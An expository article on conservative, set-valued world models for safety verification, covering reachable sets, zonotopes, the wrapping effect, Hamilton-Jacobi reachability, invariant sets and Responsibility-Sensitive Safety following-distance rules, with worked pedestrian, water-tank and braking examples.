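# Conservative world models: planning for every plausible trajectory instead of the probable ones

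## Modelling what is likely and modelling what is plausible

A world model describes how an environment changes over time in response to a system's actions. It may be a set of equations for an aircraft, a rule book for traffic at a junction, or a neural network that has learned from video how objects move. A planner or controller uses it to work out what an action would lead to before taking it. Most world models forecast the probable course of events. A *conservative* world model gives a range that covers every plausible course of events, and the controller takes an action only if the whole range is acceptable.

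Engineers have used models of this kind to keep cars and industrial robots from hitting people. The idea reached AI safety more recently. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed that advanced AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier checks against a world model. Where feasible, that model should over-approximate the system's relevant future effects by giving a set that contains all of them and possibly more.

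Most current work on "world models" has a different aim. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys learned models that condense an agent's past observations into an internal state and use that state to predict what each action would do. Such models capture statistical regularities well. But *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) points out that they often leave out the uncertainty bounds and operating limits that a safety argument depends on.

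### The basic terms

Take a car approaching a junction. Its *state* is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of the car and of everyone near it. A *trajectory* is one complete course of the state over time. A single line covers a great many models of how the state changes:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

Here x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is the action the controller chooses, and f is the rule that produces the next state. The *disturbance* w(k) is any influence on the system that the controller does not choose. Examples include a gust of wind, a pedestrian's next step, and the model's own error, since f never matches the real dynamics exactly. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) combines model mismatch, outside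 influences and measurement noise in this term.

A *safety specification* is a precise statement of which states or outcomes must not occur. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two aircraft flying in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other. A controller needs more than a specification, because a state can satisfy it even when a violation has become unavoidable. In another of the paper's examples, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

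The controller therefore needs an *operating envelope*, the states and actions within which it may work. This envelope must exclude every state from which a violation is unavoidable. The *safety margin* is the distance the controller keeps between its planned operation and the unsafe region. The size of both depends heavily on which values of w the model allows.

### One pedestrian, three models

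*Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules* (Koschi, Pek and colleagues, 2018) sorts methods for predicting pedestrians by whether they output a single behaviour, a probability distribution or a bounded set. The same division works for world models in general. For example, suppose a woman is standing still at a red light, a step back from the kerb, while an automated car approaches.

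A *nominal* model predicts a single best-guess trajectory, which in effect fixes w at one value, often zero. People standing at a red light mostly keep standing there, so the model predicts that she will be in the same place two seconds from now.

A *probabilistic* model assigns probabilities to trajectories, using a distribution for w that the modeller has estimated from past observations. For the woman at the kerb, it might give 99 per cent to waiting and one per cent to stepping out (the figures are invented). Adding context can improve the predictions. In *Context-Aware Pedestrian Motion Prediction In Urban Intersections*, Habibi, Jaipuria and How (2018) added the distance to the kerb and the state of the pedestrian light to an existing model. Accuracy improved by 12.5 per cent, and their measure of the spread of predicted trajectories fell by a factor of 2.65.

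With a *set-valued* model, the modeller assumes only that w lies in a set W. The result is the set of trajectories that may occur, with no ranking by likelihood. Koschi and colleagues treat a pedestrian as a point that can move in any direction, by default no faster than 2 metres per second and with an acceleration of at most 0.6 metres per second squared. A pedestrian who starts at rest can therefore move up to 1.2 metres in two seconds. The model's prediction for that time is a disc around her starting point with a radius of 1.2 metres, plus 0.35 metres for her body and a margin for measurement error. The states inside such a region form the *reachable set*. Computing it for more complex systems is a separate subject.

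Set-valued models are also called "nondeterministic", which misleads people who would use that word for a dice throw. Dalrymple and colleagues use it to mean that the model specifies a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier must check every one of them. LaValle (2020), in *9.2.2 Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, describes the nondeterministic model from a robot's point of view as "I have no idea what nature will do" and the probabilistic model as "I have been observing nature and gathering statistics."

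Not knowing the probabilities is also different from thinking all outcomes equally likely, and LaValle warns that conclusions from an assumed uniform distribution are dangerous. Most of the disc lies on the pavement, or on parts of the road that the car will never touch, so equal probabilities would make driving on look safe on average. Under a set-valued model, the planner has to plan for the worst point in the disc. Worst-case decisions have problems of their own, but they do not depend on probabilities that nobody has measured.

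### Accurate on average

Suppose one in a hundred people in the woman's position steps out and, after two seconds, is in the road, 1.2 metres from where they started. The nominal model predicts the other 99 exactly, so its average error is 1.2 centimetres. That would look very good in a results table, but all of the error comes from the one case the safety specification is about.

Evidence from automated driving supports the same conclusion. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving planners on 151 difficult scenes. It measured each planner's average displacement error, the mean distance between its planned path and an expert driver's. People and AI systems also labelled whether each plan introduced a danger that the expert's path did not. The planner with the lowest error (2.44 metres) introduced a danger in 65 per cent of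 scenes, compared with 51 per cent for the planner with the highest error (2.62 metres).

The three planners' errors differ by only eighteen centimetres, which is weak evidence that lower error goes with more danger, and Sun and colleagues found that within a single planner, larger errors do tend to go with threats. The more informative result is that all three planners added a threat in more than half the scenes, even though their errors count as state of the art.

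Direction matters too, but a distance score treats an error of a metre towards a cyclist the same as a metre away from one. This may partly explain an odd result in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026). In simulation, one driving model's plans lay closer to the human path in episodes that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres) than in episodes the car completed (2.0 metres). Some researchers now report large errors separately. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) adds a count of misses above a threshold to the usual averages, though the threshold is the study's own tolerance, not an agreed safety boundary.

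Planning makes the problem worse because a planner compares many candidate actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. If the model is too pessimistic about an action, the planner passes it over and the error does no harm. But as Wang and colleagues describe, optimization favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A model's error on a test set of ordinary actions can therefore understate its error on the actions a planner selects.

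A probabilistic model improves on a nominal one because it can at least represent an outcome with a one per cent probability. But safety then depends on the small probabilities, which have the least data behind them. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at a probability of one in a billion. Nobody has recorded enough pedestrians to estimate a probability that small directly, so it would have to come from the assumed shape of the distribution.

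### Sound and tight

A model can also be vague and still useful. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives an example in her post *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. A model implies only that the temperature in some system will be less than 50, so it could be 12 or 49. If the equipment fails at 80, the claim rules out that failure. A forecast of 31.4 with a typical error of two degrees does not, because it doesn't limit how large an untypical error could be. If the equipment fails at 45, the claim is just as true but doesn't help.

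A model is *sound* if it includes every behaviour the real system can show. A set is *tight* if it contains little beyond what can really happen. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, "sound" means that every conclusion drawn from the model is true. The two definitions of "sound" agree, because the statement "the state will lie in this set" is always true exactly when the set includes every state the system can reach.

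Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because the set of all conceivable states is sound, but a controller can't use that set to choose an action. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes a milder case, in which two automated vehicles approach a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. Conventional methods predict such a large region for the pedestrian that neither vehicle can proceed. The pedestrian is safe, but the vehicles have stopped for movements the pedestrian was never going to make.

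Lützow and colleagues handle the conflict by making containment a requirement and tightness a goal. When they fit a model, every measured trajectory must lie inside the predicted sets, and among the models that pass, they look for the one with the smallest sets. This priority makes sense because a loose model only makes a car wait longer than necessary, while an unsound one voids the guarantee, and there may be no sign of that until an accident.

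Much of the dispute over using such models for advanced AI is about whether anyone can have both properties at once outside well-understood machinery. One reply under Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible. Another asks how anyone would produce one for human psychology.

### What counts as plausible

"Plausible" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Wang and colleagues use "perceptual plausibility" for generated video that looks right, and warn that its physics may still be wrong. A conservative model needs a definite set of plausible trajectories, so its designers must decide which trajectories to exclude, unless they include all of them.

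LaValle's *9.5.3 Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model* (2020) shows that it is hard to decide which errors to count as possible, even for a simple sensor. A sonar measures the distance from a robot to a wall by listening for an echo. Occasionally it misses the echo and reports an infinite distance. If the designer counts infinite errors as possible, the sonar is useless under worst-case reasoning. If the designer leaves them out, the robot can work, but its "guaranteed" performance may fail in practice.

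The pedestrian's disc has the same weakness. Koschi and colleagues took the limit of 0.6 metres per second squared from labelled video of people walking, and 2 metres per second is roughly where walking turns into running. They tested the limits on 11 recorded pedestrians and then on 389 more from a street in Zurich, and every recorded position fell inside the predicted region. That is strong evidence for people who are walking, but much weaker evidence for someone who bolts from a standstill. At 0.6 metres per second squared, a person needs more than two seconds to reach an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, and many people are quicker. The method raises its limits when the car measures a higher speed or acceleration, but that happens only after the pedestrian has started moving.

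The full method narrows the set further by keeping only the part of the disc where traffic rules allow a pedestrian to be. The woman at the red light can obey the rules by staying on the pavement, so the set excludes the road in front of her until she is moving too fast to stop at the kerb or has stepped off it. Until then, the lane ahead is clear under both the set-valued model and the nominal model. Koschi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds "for given model assumptions", and they suggest loosening the rules for a child playing at the side of the road.

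Koschi and Althoff (2020) speak of "acceptable" behaviour in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, a later version that also covers vehicles, cyclists and people hidden from view. They list each limit with its source. For example, the limit on acceleration comes from tyre friction, and the ban on reversing comes from the international convention on road traffic. The user decides how strictly the rules apply, including the factor by which drivers exceed the speed limit.

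Koschi and Althoff expect the objection that nobody can restrict what other people do. They answer that guarantees under legal assumptions are better than none, and that most probabilistic methods offer none. That seems right, but the guarantee covers only pedestrians who follow the rules and those whose violations become apparent early enough for the car to react.

The margin the car must leave depends on the choice of set. With the traffic rules in force, the car may pass the woman at full speed in the near lane. With only the acceleration limit of 0.6 metres per second squared, it has to stay about a metre and a half from where she stands, and further away if it needs more than two seconds to pass. With a limit of 2 metres per second squared, which a running child can manage, the disc reaches three metres in the same two seconds, even with the cap on speed. That covers most of the lane,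 so the car has to slow down enough to be able to stop.

Dalrymple and colleagues want society's criteria for acceptable risk to come, ideally, from collective deliberation. The set of plausible trajectories can matter as much as those criteria. In the pedestrian model, a table of default values defines the set, and four researchers took those values from a video dataset and a standard for positioning guards on machinery. Those may be good sources, but any conservative model's guarantee is only as informative as the explanation of who chose the set, on what grounds, and what margin follows from it.

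## How a set of trajectories becomes a safety guarantee

Once designers have chosen a set W of disturbances, they still have to use it to show that a particular system will never enter a particular region. The argument is short, and most of the difficulty is in the computation. Any doubt about the conclusion is mostly about one premise.

### The containment argument

The reachable set at step k contains every state the system can reach at that step from any permitted starting state under any sequence of disturbances from W. If a controller reacts to measurements, its rule becomes part of f, so the set also covers its reactions. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, also define the union of these sets over a time interval. Safety checks need that union because a system keeps moving between time steps. A fast car could be in front of a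 barrier at one step and beyond it at the next, so neither set touches the barrier even though the car has gone through it.

Write Real(k) for the states the real system can be in at step k, Model(k) for the model's reachable set, and Unsafe for the states that the safety specification forbids. The argument has two premises, which must hold for every k:

Real(k) ⊆ Model(k)

Model(k) ∩ Unsafe = ∅

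Model(k) contains every real state and no unsafe ones, so no real state is unsafe. This argument doesn't involve probabilities, and it holds even if the middle of the model's set is a poor forecast.

Lützow and colleagues call the first premise *reachset conformance*. In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2024) state that it is both necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from a model to a system. It is necessary because, if the real system could reach even one state outside the model's set, somebody could write a specification that forbids only that state, and the model would satisfy it while the system could violate it.

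Conformance concerns states at single moments, so the model does not have to reproduce any whole trajectory. That is enough for a requirement like "the level must never pass this line", but it may not be enough for "the level must not stay above this line for ten minutes in a row", which depends on the order of events. Lützow and Althoff mention a stricter relation for such properties, but it requires the system's state to be observable.

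A computer can check the second premise by calculation, but the first is a claim about the world, which calculating with the model cannot establish. Modellers can derive W from physical law or fit it to measurements, but as Lützow and Althoff point out, a finite number of samples can only confirm conformance for those samples.

### When the check fails

Usually nobody can compute Model(k) exactly either. For many types of system, Althoff and colleagues explain, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state. This is true even of some systems that only switch between constant speeds. Engineers therefore compute an over-approximation, which puts another link in the chain:

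Real(k) ⊆ Model(k) ⊆ Computed(k)

If Computed(k) misses the unsafe region, the conclusion follows as before. If it touches the unsafe region, the check fails, but this may be a false alarm. The unsafe states in Computed(k) may be ones that the algorithm added and the model cannot reach, or ones that the model can reach only through disturbances that never occur in reality.

Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017), in *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, describe an algorithm that checks whether any trajectory can reach an unsafe region. It covers the possible starting states with small balls and simulates one trajectory from the centre of each. It then widens the trajectory into a tube, using a bound on how far apart two trajectories can drift when they start close together. If the tube misses the unsafe region, that ball needs no further checking. If the simulated trajectory itself enters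 the unsafe region, the algorithm has found a counterexample, at least for the model, and stops. If only the widened part touches the region, the algorithm divides the ball into smaller ones and tries again. The procedure always ends when the system is safe or unsafe by some margin, but it can keep dividing forever in a borderline case.

Fan and colleagues applied their tool to emergency braking. Two cars travel at 30 metres per second, 40 to 50 metres apart. The front car brakes, and the car behind brakes after a delay of 0.7 to 2.4 seconds. They split the ranges of gap and delay into 170 combinations. For each one, the tool either proved that the cars stay at least two metres apart until they stop or put an upper limit on the speed of the collision. With a gap of 40 to 41 metres and a delay of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds, the limit was 17.5 metres per second. The vehicle model was a black box, so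 the tool had to estimate its bound on drift from sample runs, and the proofs hold only if that bound is right.

Dividing the starting set removes only the slack the algorithm added. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) computes a set that lies entirely inside the model's reachable set, which gives another way to check whether slack is the cause. If that inner set touches the unsafe region, the model can definitely reach that region. Neither technique helps if W itself contains disturbances that never occur. Only a smaller W fixes that, and choosing one means making a new assumption about the world.

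### A valve that sticks

A small example shows what a set-valued model protects against. Water runs out of a tank while a valve lets in new water to keep the level on target. Let x be the level's deviation from the target in centimetres. Each minute a tenth of any deviation drains away, and the valve lets in slightly too much or too little, which is the disturbance w:

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + w(k), with x(0) = 0

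Suppose the engineers know only that w stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The largest possible deviation B then satisfies B(k+1) = 0.9B(k) + 0.5. This gives B(k) = 5(1 − 0.9^k), which rises towards 5.

Now suppose they treat w as random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, independent from one minute to the next. Variances add when disturbances are independent, so the variance of x follows V(k+1) = 0.81V(k) + 0.0625. It settles at 0.0625/0.19, or about 0.33, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.57. An engineer allowing for three standard deviations would leave 1.72 centimetres of room.

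Suppose the tank overflows at 4 centimetres above target. Under the probabilistic model with normally distributed noise, that is seven standard deviations from the target, and the chance of an overflow in any given minute is less than two in a trillion. But if the valve sticks at w = 0.5, the level passes 4 centimetres in the sixteenth minute and keeps rising towards 5. Each of those sixteen disturbances is only two standard deviations from zero, a size that occurs regularly.

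Most of the error comes from assuming that the disturbances are independent. Independent disturbances partly cancel, but the disturbances from a stuck valve all push the same way. In the table, the standard deviation of w stays at 0.25, and only the correlation between one minute's disturbance and the next varies.

| Correlation between successive disturbances | Long-run standard deviation of x | Three standard deviations |
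|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.57 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 2.79 |
| 0.9 | 1.77 | 5.31 |
| 1 (stuck at an unknown value) | 2.50 | 7.50 |

The figures in the last two rows exceed 5 only because the three-standard-deviation rule doesn't account for the limit on w. The spread is more than four times as large with a stuck valve as with independent noise, even though a typical disturbance is the same size.

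The set W contains every pattern of disturbances up to 0.5, including a stuck valve and patterns nobody has thought of. A probabilistic model could also include a stuck valve, and would then give a wide distribution too, but someone would have to think of the fault and estimate how often it happens. The drawback of using W is that the tank needs 5 centimetres of room instead of 1.72, even on days when the valve works. The 0.5 limit is still an assumption, and if the valve can jam at 0.8, the level tends to 8 centimetres.

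The same independence assumption can also be made about two different quantities. Fan and colleagues estimate how likely each braking scenario is by multiplying the probability of the gap by the probability of the reaction time, and they acknowledge that this assumes the two are independent. For gaps of 41 to 42 metres and delays of 1.0 to 1.1 seconds, they get 0.19 × 0.139, or about 0.026. But a tired driver may both follow too closely and brake too late, which would make the worst combinations more common than estimated. The proofs that certain combinations are safe don't depend on independence.

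### Computing the sets

For the tank, the calculation needs only two numbers per step, a lower and an upper limit. With several state variables, the same method uses one interval for each, and together the intervals form a box. Each new upper limit is calculated from the combination of old limits that makes the variable largest.

This works very well when a rise in one variable never lowers another. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) proves that linear systems of this kind can reach the top and bottom corners of the computed box, so the box is as small as possible however many steps the computation takes. In other systems, a single step still gives the smallest possible box, but a chain of steps can give one that is larger than necessary.

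Boxes cannot record that two variables move together. If a car that brakes early is always both slower and further back, a box for its speed and position still includes a car that is fast and far back. A *zonotope* can do better. It consists of a centre c and a list of direction vectors, called generators:

c + λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₚgₚ, where each λ lies between −1 and 1

In two dimensions this gives a polygon such as a parallelogram, or a hexagon whose opposite sides are parallel and equal in length. Each step of a linear system multiplies the set by a matrix and adds W. For a zonotope, the computer multiplies the centre and generators by the matrix, then adds the centre of W and appends W's generators to the list. Both operations are exact and take little computation. A zonotope with 20 generators in ten dimensions can be stored as 210 numbers, but describing it by its flat faces could require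 as many as 335,920 faces, according to a formula that Lützow and Althoff cite.

Most real systems are nonlinear. A common approach, which Althoff and colleagues describe, is to replace the dynamics with a linear approximation near the current set, compute a bound on the approximation error, and add that bound to the disturbance. The resulting set still contains every state the nonlinear model can reach. But the error bound grows with the size of the set, so overestimating the set at one step makes the overestimate larger at the next.

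### Why the sets swell

If an upright square is turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. If the computation keeps only the box, the next turn rotates the whole box, including the corners outside the square, and the sides grow by √2 again. After ten turns the box's sides are 32 times as long as the square's, which have not changed.

This is the *wrapping effect*. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, tested two ways of handling it on a rotating square with sides of 0.1. Their program outputs a collection of small boxes that must stay within 0.02 of the true set. It needed more and more boxes as the square rotated when it propagated upright boxes internally, but only 85 at each of nine moments in a full turn when it stored the set's orientation between steps.

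The effect can make a stable system look unstable. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) studies systems in which every trajectory converges while the computed intervals grow exponentially. For example, if the square shrinks by a tenth with every 45-degree turn, its true side after ten turns is 0.35 times the original. The computed boxes grow by a factor of 0.9 × √2 per turn, so after ten turns the box is more than 11 times as wide as the original square.

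Zonotopes rotate with the system, so rotation alone adds no error. But their list of generators gets longer with every step. To keep the computation manageable, programs replace a long list with a shorter one that describes a slightly larger set, and doing this repeatedly brings the wrapping effect back. Althoff and colleagues note that smaller time steps then no longer guarantee a more accurate answer.

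For linear systems whose dynamics do not change over time, there is a neat way out. If A is the matrix that advances the state by one step, the reachable set after k steps is the sum

AᵏX₀ + W + AW + A²W + … + Aᵏ⁻¹W

where X₀ is the set of starting states. The obvious method multiplies the whole accumulated set by A at every step, including whatever the last simplification added. Instead, the program can multiply only the newest term by A and add the result to a running total. The total never goes through the matrix again, so its slack never gets turned and wrapped. This removes the wrapping effect, and the cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

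Uncertainty about the dynamics themselves is harder to handle. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (2026) multiplies an uncertain matrix by an uncertain state, each with its own list of generators. Some terms in the product multiply a coefficient of the matrix by a coefficient of the state. The method lets these terms vary independently, although shared coefficients actually link them. The number of generators also grows quickly. If the matrix and the state have ten each, the product has 120, and another step without simplification would produce 1,330.

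This is nearly the reverse of what went wrong with the tank. If a set computation ignores a link between two quantities, it includes combinations that cannot happen, so the set is too large but still sound. A probabilistic calculation produces too narrow a distribution when it ignores the link between disturbances that push the same way.

Some slack comes from the shape of the set alone. Zhang and Yap give an example in which the true reachable set is a thin curve, part of a parabola. Even if the computation makes no error, any single convex shape that contains the curve, including the smallest box, is mostly empty. Many small boxes can follow the curve more closely, but their program needed 213 boxes to stay within 0.3 of it and 46,421 to stay within 0.02. The number of boxes also multiplies with each added variable, since cutting each of n ranges into ten pieces makes 10ⁿ boxes.

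### A game against the disturbance

The methods so far work forwards from the system's current state. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* usually works backwards from the unsafe region to find every state from which the system could end up there. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) sets up the problem as a game in which one player chooses the control and the other chooses the disturbance. In the paper's example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, one aircraft is the controller and the other is the disturbance.

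The designer picks a function g that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones, such as the distance to the unsafe region. Each state x then gets a value:

V(x) = the lowest g along the trajectory from x, when the controller plays to raise it and the disturbance plays to lower it

If V(x) is positive, some control strategy keeps the system safe over the period in question, whichever disturbances in W occur. Bansal and colleagues call the remaining states the "effective" unsafe set. In these states, the worst disturbance can force a violation even against the best control.

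The earlier example of a car heading for a wall at 100 miles per hour shows how much larger the effective unsafe set can be than the unsafe region. The car travels about 45 metres per second, so if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 125 metres to stop. If the road may be wet and W includes braking as weak as 5 metres per second squared, it needs 200 metres. The unsafe region is the wall, but at that speed the effective unsafe set also includes the 200 metres in front of it.

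In the game, the disturbance may depend on the control at the same instant, but not on future controls. A real gust of wind does not react to steering, but Bansal and colleagues point out that one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for whatever control is chosen, and a guarantee has to cover that one.

The method handles nonlinear systems and sets of any shape, and it produces a controller as well as the safe set. Its drawback is the amount of computation, because a program normally computes V on a grid that covers the whole state space. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) points out that many of the forward methods scale far better, because their computation is polynomial in the number of variables. For linear systems, Althoff and colleagues describe techniques that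 can handle more than 1,000 variables.

In *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances*, Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016) reduce the computation by treating some state variables as disturbances. Instead of tracking those variables, the method assumes that they take the worst possible values at every moment. This makes the grid lower-dimensional and the answer more pessimistic, but the researchers prove that the answer errs only in the safe direction.

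In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found errors in standard theorems for reading the safe set off V. One theorem lacked a condition on the dynamics, and in their counterexample it wrongly classifies a state as lost when the controller can save it. More worryingly, another treats the edge of a target region incorrectly, which gives a false guarantee that a controller can reach a target when a disturbance can prevent it. Both counterexamples concern states where V is exactly zero, so a designer can avoid them by keeping V clearly above zero, and Hirsch and colleagues say that practitioners have no immediate cause for concern.

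### From a finite check to unlimited time

A computer can only work through finitely many steps, while a tank may run for years. The usual solution is to find a set that the system cannot leave. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, call a set S *robust positively invariant* if it meets two conditions. Every state in S must satisfy the constraints, and from every state in S, every disturbance in W must lead to another state in S. If F(S) stands for all states that the system can reach from S in one step, and X for the states that satisfy the constraints, this is

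F(S) ⊆ S ⊆ X

The condition covers only one step, but it can be applied again after each one, so it covers all of them.

For the tank, the interval from −5 to 5 is invariant, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5. So is the interval from −6 to 6, since 0.9 × 6 + 0.5 = 5.9. Suppose the level starts 8 centimetres too high and the tank now overflows at 9. The highest possible level falls to 7.7 after one minute, and after eleven minutes all possible levels lie between −0.9 and 5.9. These are inside the interval from −6 to 6, where they will stay, so eleven steps of computation are enough to prove that the tank never overflows, provided that w stays within its limit. If the valve wears out and w can reach 1, the level can approach 10, which is above the overflow point, so the guarantee no longer holds.

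Over-approximation can even help the computation finish. Starting from zero, the tank's exact reachable sets keep growing towards 5 but never reach it, so a program that runs until they stop growing would run forever. If it enlarges the set to ±5 or ±6, the one-step check succeeds immediately. Althoff and colleagues describe deliberate enlargement as a way to make such computations end, though for more complicated systems it works only if the enlarged set is invariant and doesn't overlap the unsafe region.

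To find the largest invariant set, a program can start from X and remove every state from which some disturbance leads outside. Some of the remaining states may now lead outside the smaller set, so the program repeats the removal until nothing changes. Suppose the tank overflows at 4 centimetres above target and must not fall more than 4 below it. The allowed deviation shrinks from 4 centimetres to 3.89, then to 3.77, and after sixteen rounds no states are left. No starting level is safe forever in this tank, which is consistent with the stuck valve making it overflow in the sixteenth minute.

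Wang and Axehill prove a general version of this result. Stable systems with bounded disturbances have a smallest closed invariant set, which for the tank is the interval from −5 to 5. If the constraints include their own boundary, some states are safe forever exactly when this smallest set fits inside the constraints. They also prove that the trimming ends after a finite number of rounds if an invariant set fits inside the constraints with room to spare and one of the trimmed sets is bounded. Their theory allows the dynamics to vary as well as the disturbance. For example, if the share of the deviation that drains away each minute can vary from 5 to 10 per cent, the tank's smallest invariant interval doubles to ±10.

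The tank has a fixed rule, but a controller with a choice of actions can often keep the system inside a set that it would otherwise leave. In *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, Rungger and Tabuada (2016) give two methods for approximating the largest set in which some controller can keep the system against every disturbance. The first approximates the set from outside, as closely as the user likes but with a small violation of the constraints. The second approximates it from inside. A strict guarantee requires the inside approximation, because a set that a controller treats as safe must err on the small side, unlike a reachable set, which must err on the large side.

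For a car, the final set is often standing still in a place where it endangers nobody. A planner that checks its sets while driving can accept a manoeuvre of a few seconds if it also has a braking plan that ends in such a place. It does not need to predict traffic for the rest of the journey.

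## Bounds from physics and from foreseeable behaviour

To keep a braking plan ready, a car has to calculate how far it will travel before it stops and where everyone else could be by then. Both calculations depend on limits on speed, acceleration, braking and reaction time, and in traffic these limits define the set W. Some of them are physical, but the ones that determine how much room a car leaves tend to come from law, custom or committee decisions, even though people often call the limits physical.

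### From limits to a region

Suppose an oncoming car is travelling at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h) and its tyres can accelerate it at up to 8 metres per second squared in any direction, the default value Koschi and Althoff use. If the driver did nothing, the car would travel 27.8 metres in two seconds. Braking, speeding up or steering can shift it from that point by at most ½ × 8 × 2², or 16 metres. Its reachable positions therefore fill a disc of that radius, to which the modeller adds the size of the car. After three seconds the radius is 36 metres.

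That disc is of little use to a planner. If the centres of the two lanes are 3.5 metres apart, a car swerving at 8 metres per second squared gets from one to the other in 0.94 seconds. Any oncoming car could be in the planner's lane within a second, so the planner would have to stop whenever one approached. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a similar problem on a motorway. A car with others on all four sides cannot stop one of them from hitting it, and forbidding it from ever being in that position "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

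Modellers therefore start with everything the other car can do and cut the set down.

| Set | What the oncoming car may do | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | Anything its tyres, engine and steering allow, including a swerve across the centre line | Mechanics |
| Lawful | Keep to its side, obey the speed limit, give way | Traffic law |
| Reasonably foreseeable | Drive somewhat too fast, cut a corner, run a red light | Judgement about how people drive |
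| Likely | Carry on in its lane at about its present speed | Past observation |

The lawful and foreseeable sets overlap, but neither contains the other, although diagrams usually show each set inside the one before. Speeding, for example, is foreseeable but unlawful. Koschi and Althoff combine the two in a set that follows traffic law but by default allows drivers to exceed the speed limit by 20 per cent. Whichever set a designer picks, they assume that other people will not do anything physically possible that falls outside it.

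### The gap behind another car

The best-known rule of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS turns the legal duty to take "reasonable care" into formulas, the simplest of which gives the gap a car must leave behind the car in front.

The calculation assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and during that time it may even be speeding up. It then brakes, but only as hard as the rule obliges it to. Write v for the rear car's speed, u for the front car's, a for the rear car's greatest acceleration while responding, b for the least braking it then applies, and B for the hardest braking of the front car. Before it stands still, the rear car travels

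vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

and the front car travels u² / 2B. The required gap is the first distance minus the second, or zero if that is negative.

Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the proof assumes B is larger than b. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car slows down faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

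Here is the rule applied to two cars travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a response time of one second. Braking and acceleration are in metres per second squared.

| Assumptions | Rear car travels | Front car travels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration; both brake at 4 | 142.5 m | 112.5 m | 30 m |
| Rear accelerates at 3, then brakes at 4; front brakes at 8 | 167.6 m | 56.3 m | 111 m |
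| The same, but the front car stops dead | 167.6 m | 0 m | 168 m |

Every row uses the same cars, speeds and response time. The first and second gaps differ by 81 metres, of which 25 come from allowing for the rear car to accelerate and 56 from allowing for the front car to brake harder.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that drivers commonly keep less than 45 metres at this speed, and on a busy motorway a gap of 111 metres is unrealistic. They add that an automated car can react faster than a person and rely on stronger brakes. If the rear car responds in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of only 30 metres, even if the front car brakes at 8. This shorter gap is safe only if the rear car is certain to achieve its 7 metres per second squared.

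When the gap falls below the required distance, the rear car has time ρ to respond, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over successive episodes that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proves that no collision occurs, for travel along the lane, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

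Both proofs need the front car to respect its limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a front car may be physically able to brake harder than B, and that if it does, the proof fails and there may be a crash. Setting B very high makes the model sound in more cases, but in the extreme the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which is the case in the 168-metre row. The researchers want regulators to settle the values.

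The rule aims only to ensure that the car never causes an accident, so the car can still be in one. Suppose the front car, 111 metres ahead, swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car just beyond it. The rear car needs 142.5 metres to stop even if it was not accelerating, so it hits the stationary car at about 16 metres per second. Under RSS, the rear car is not to blame, because it was entitled to assume that the front car was keeping its own safe distance, even though a larger gap could have prevented the collision.

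### What the car cannot see

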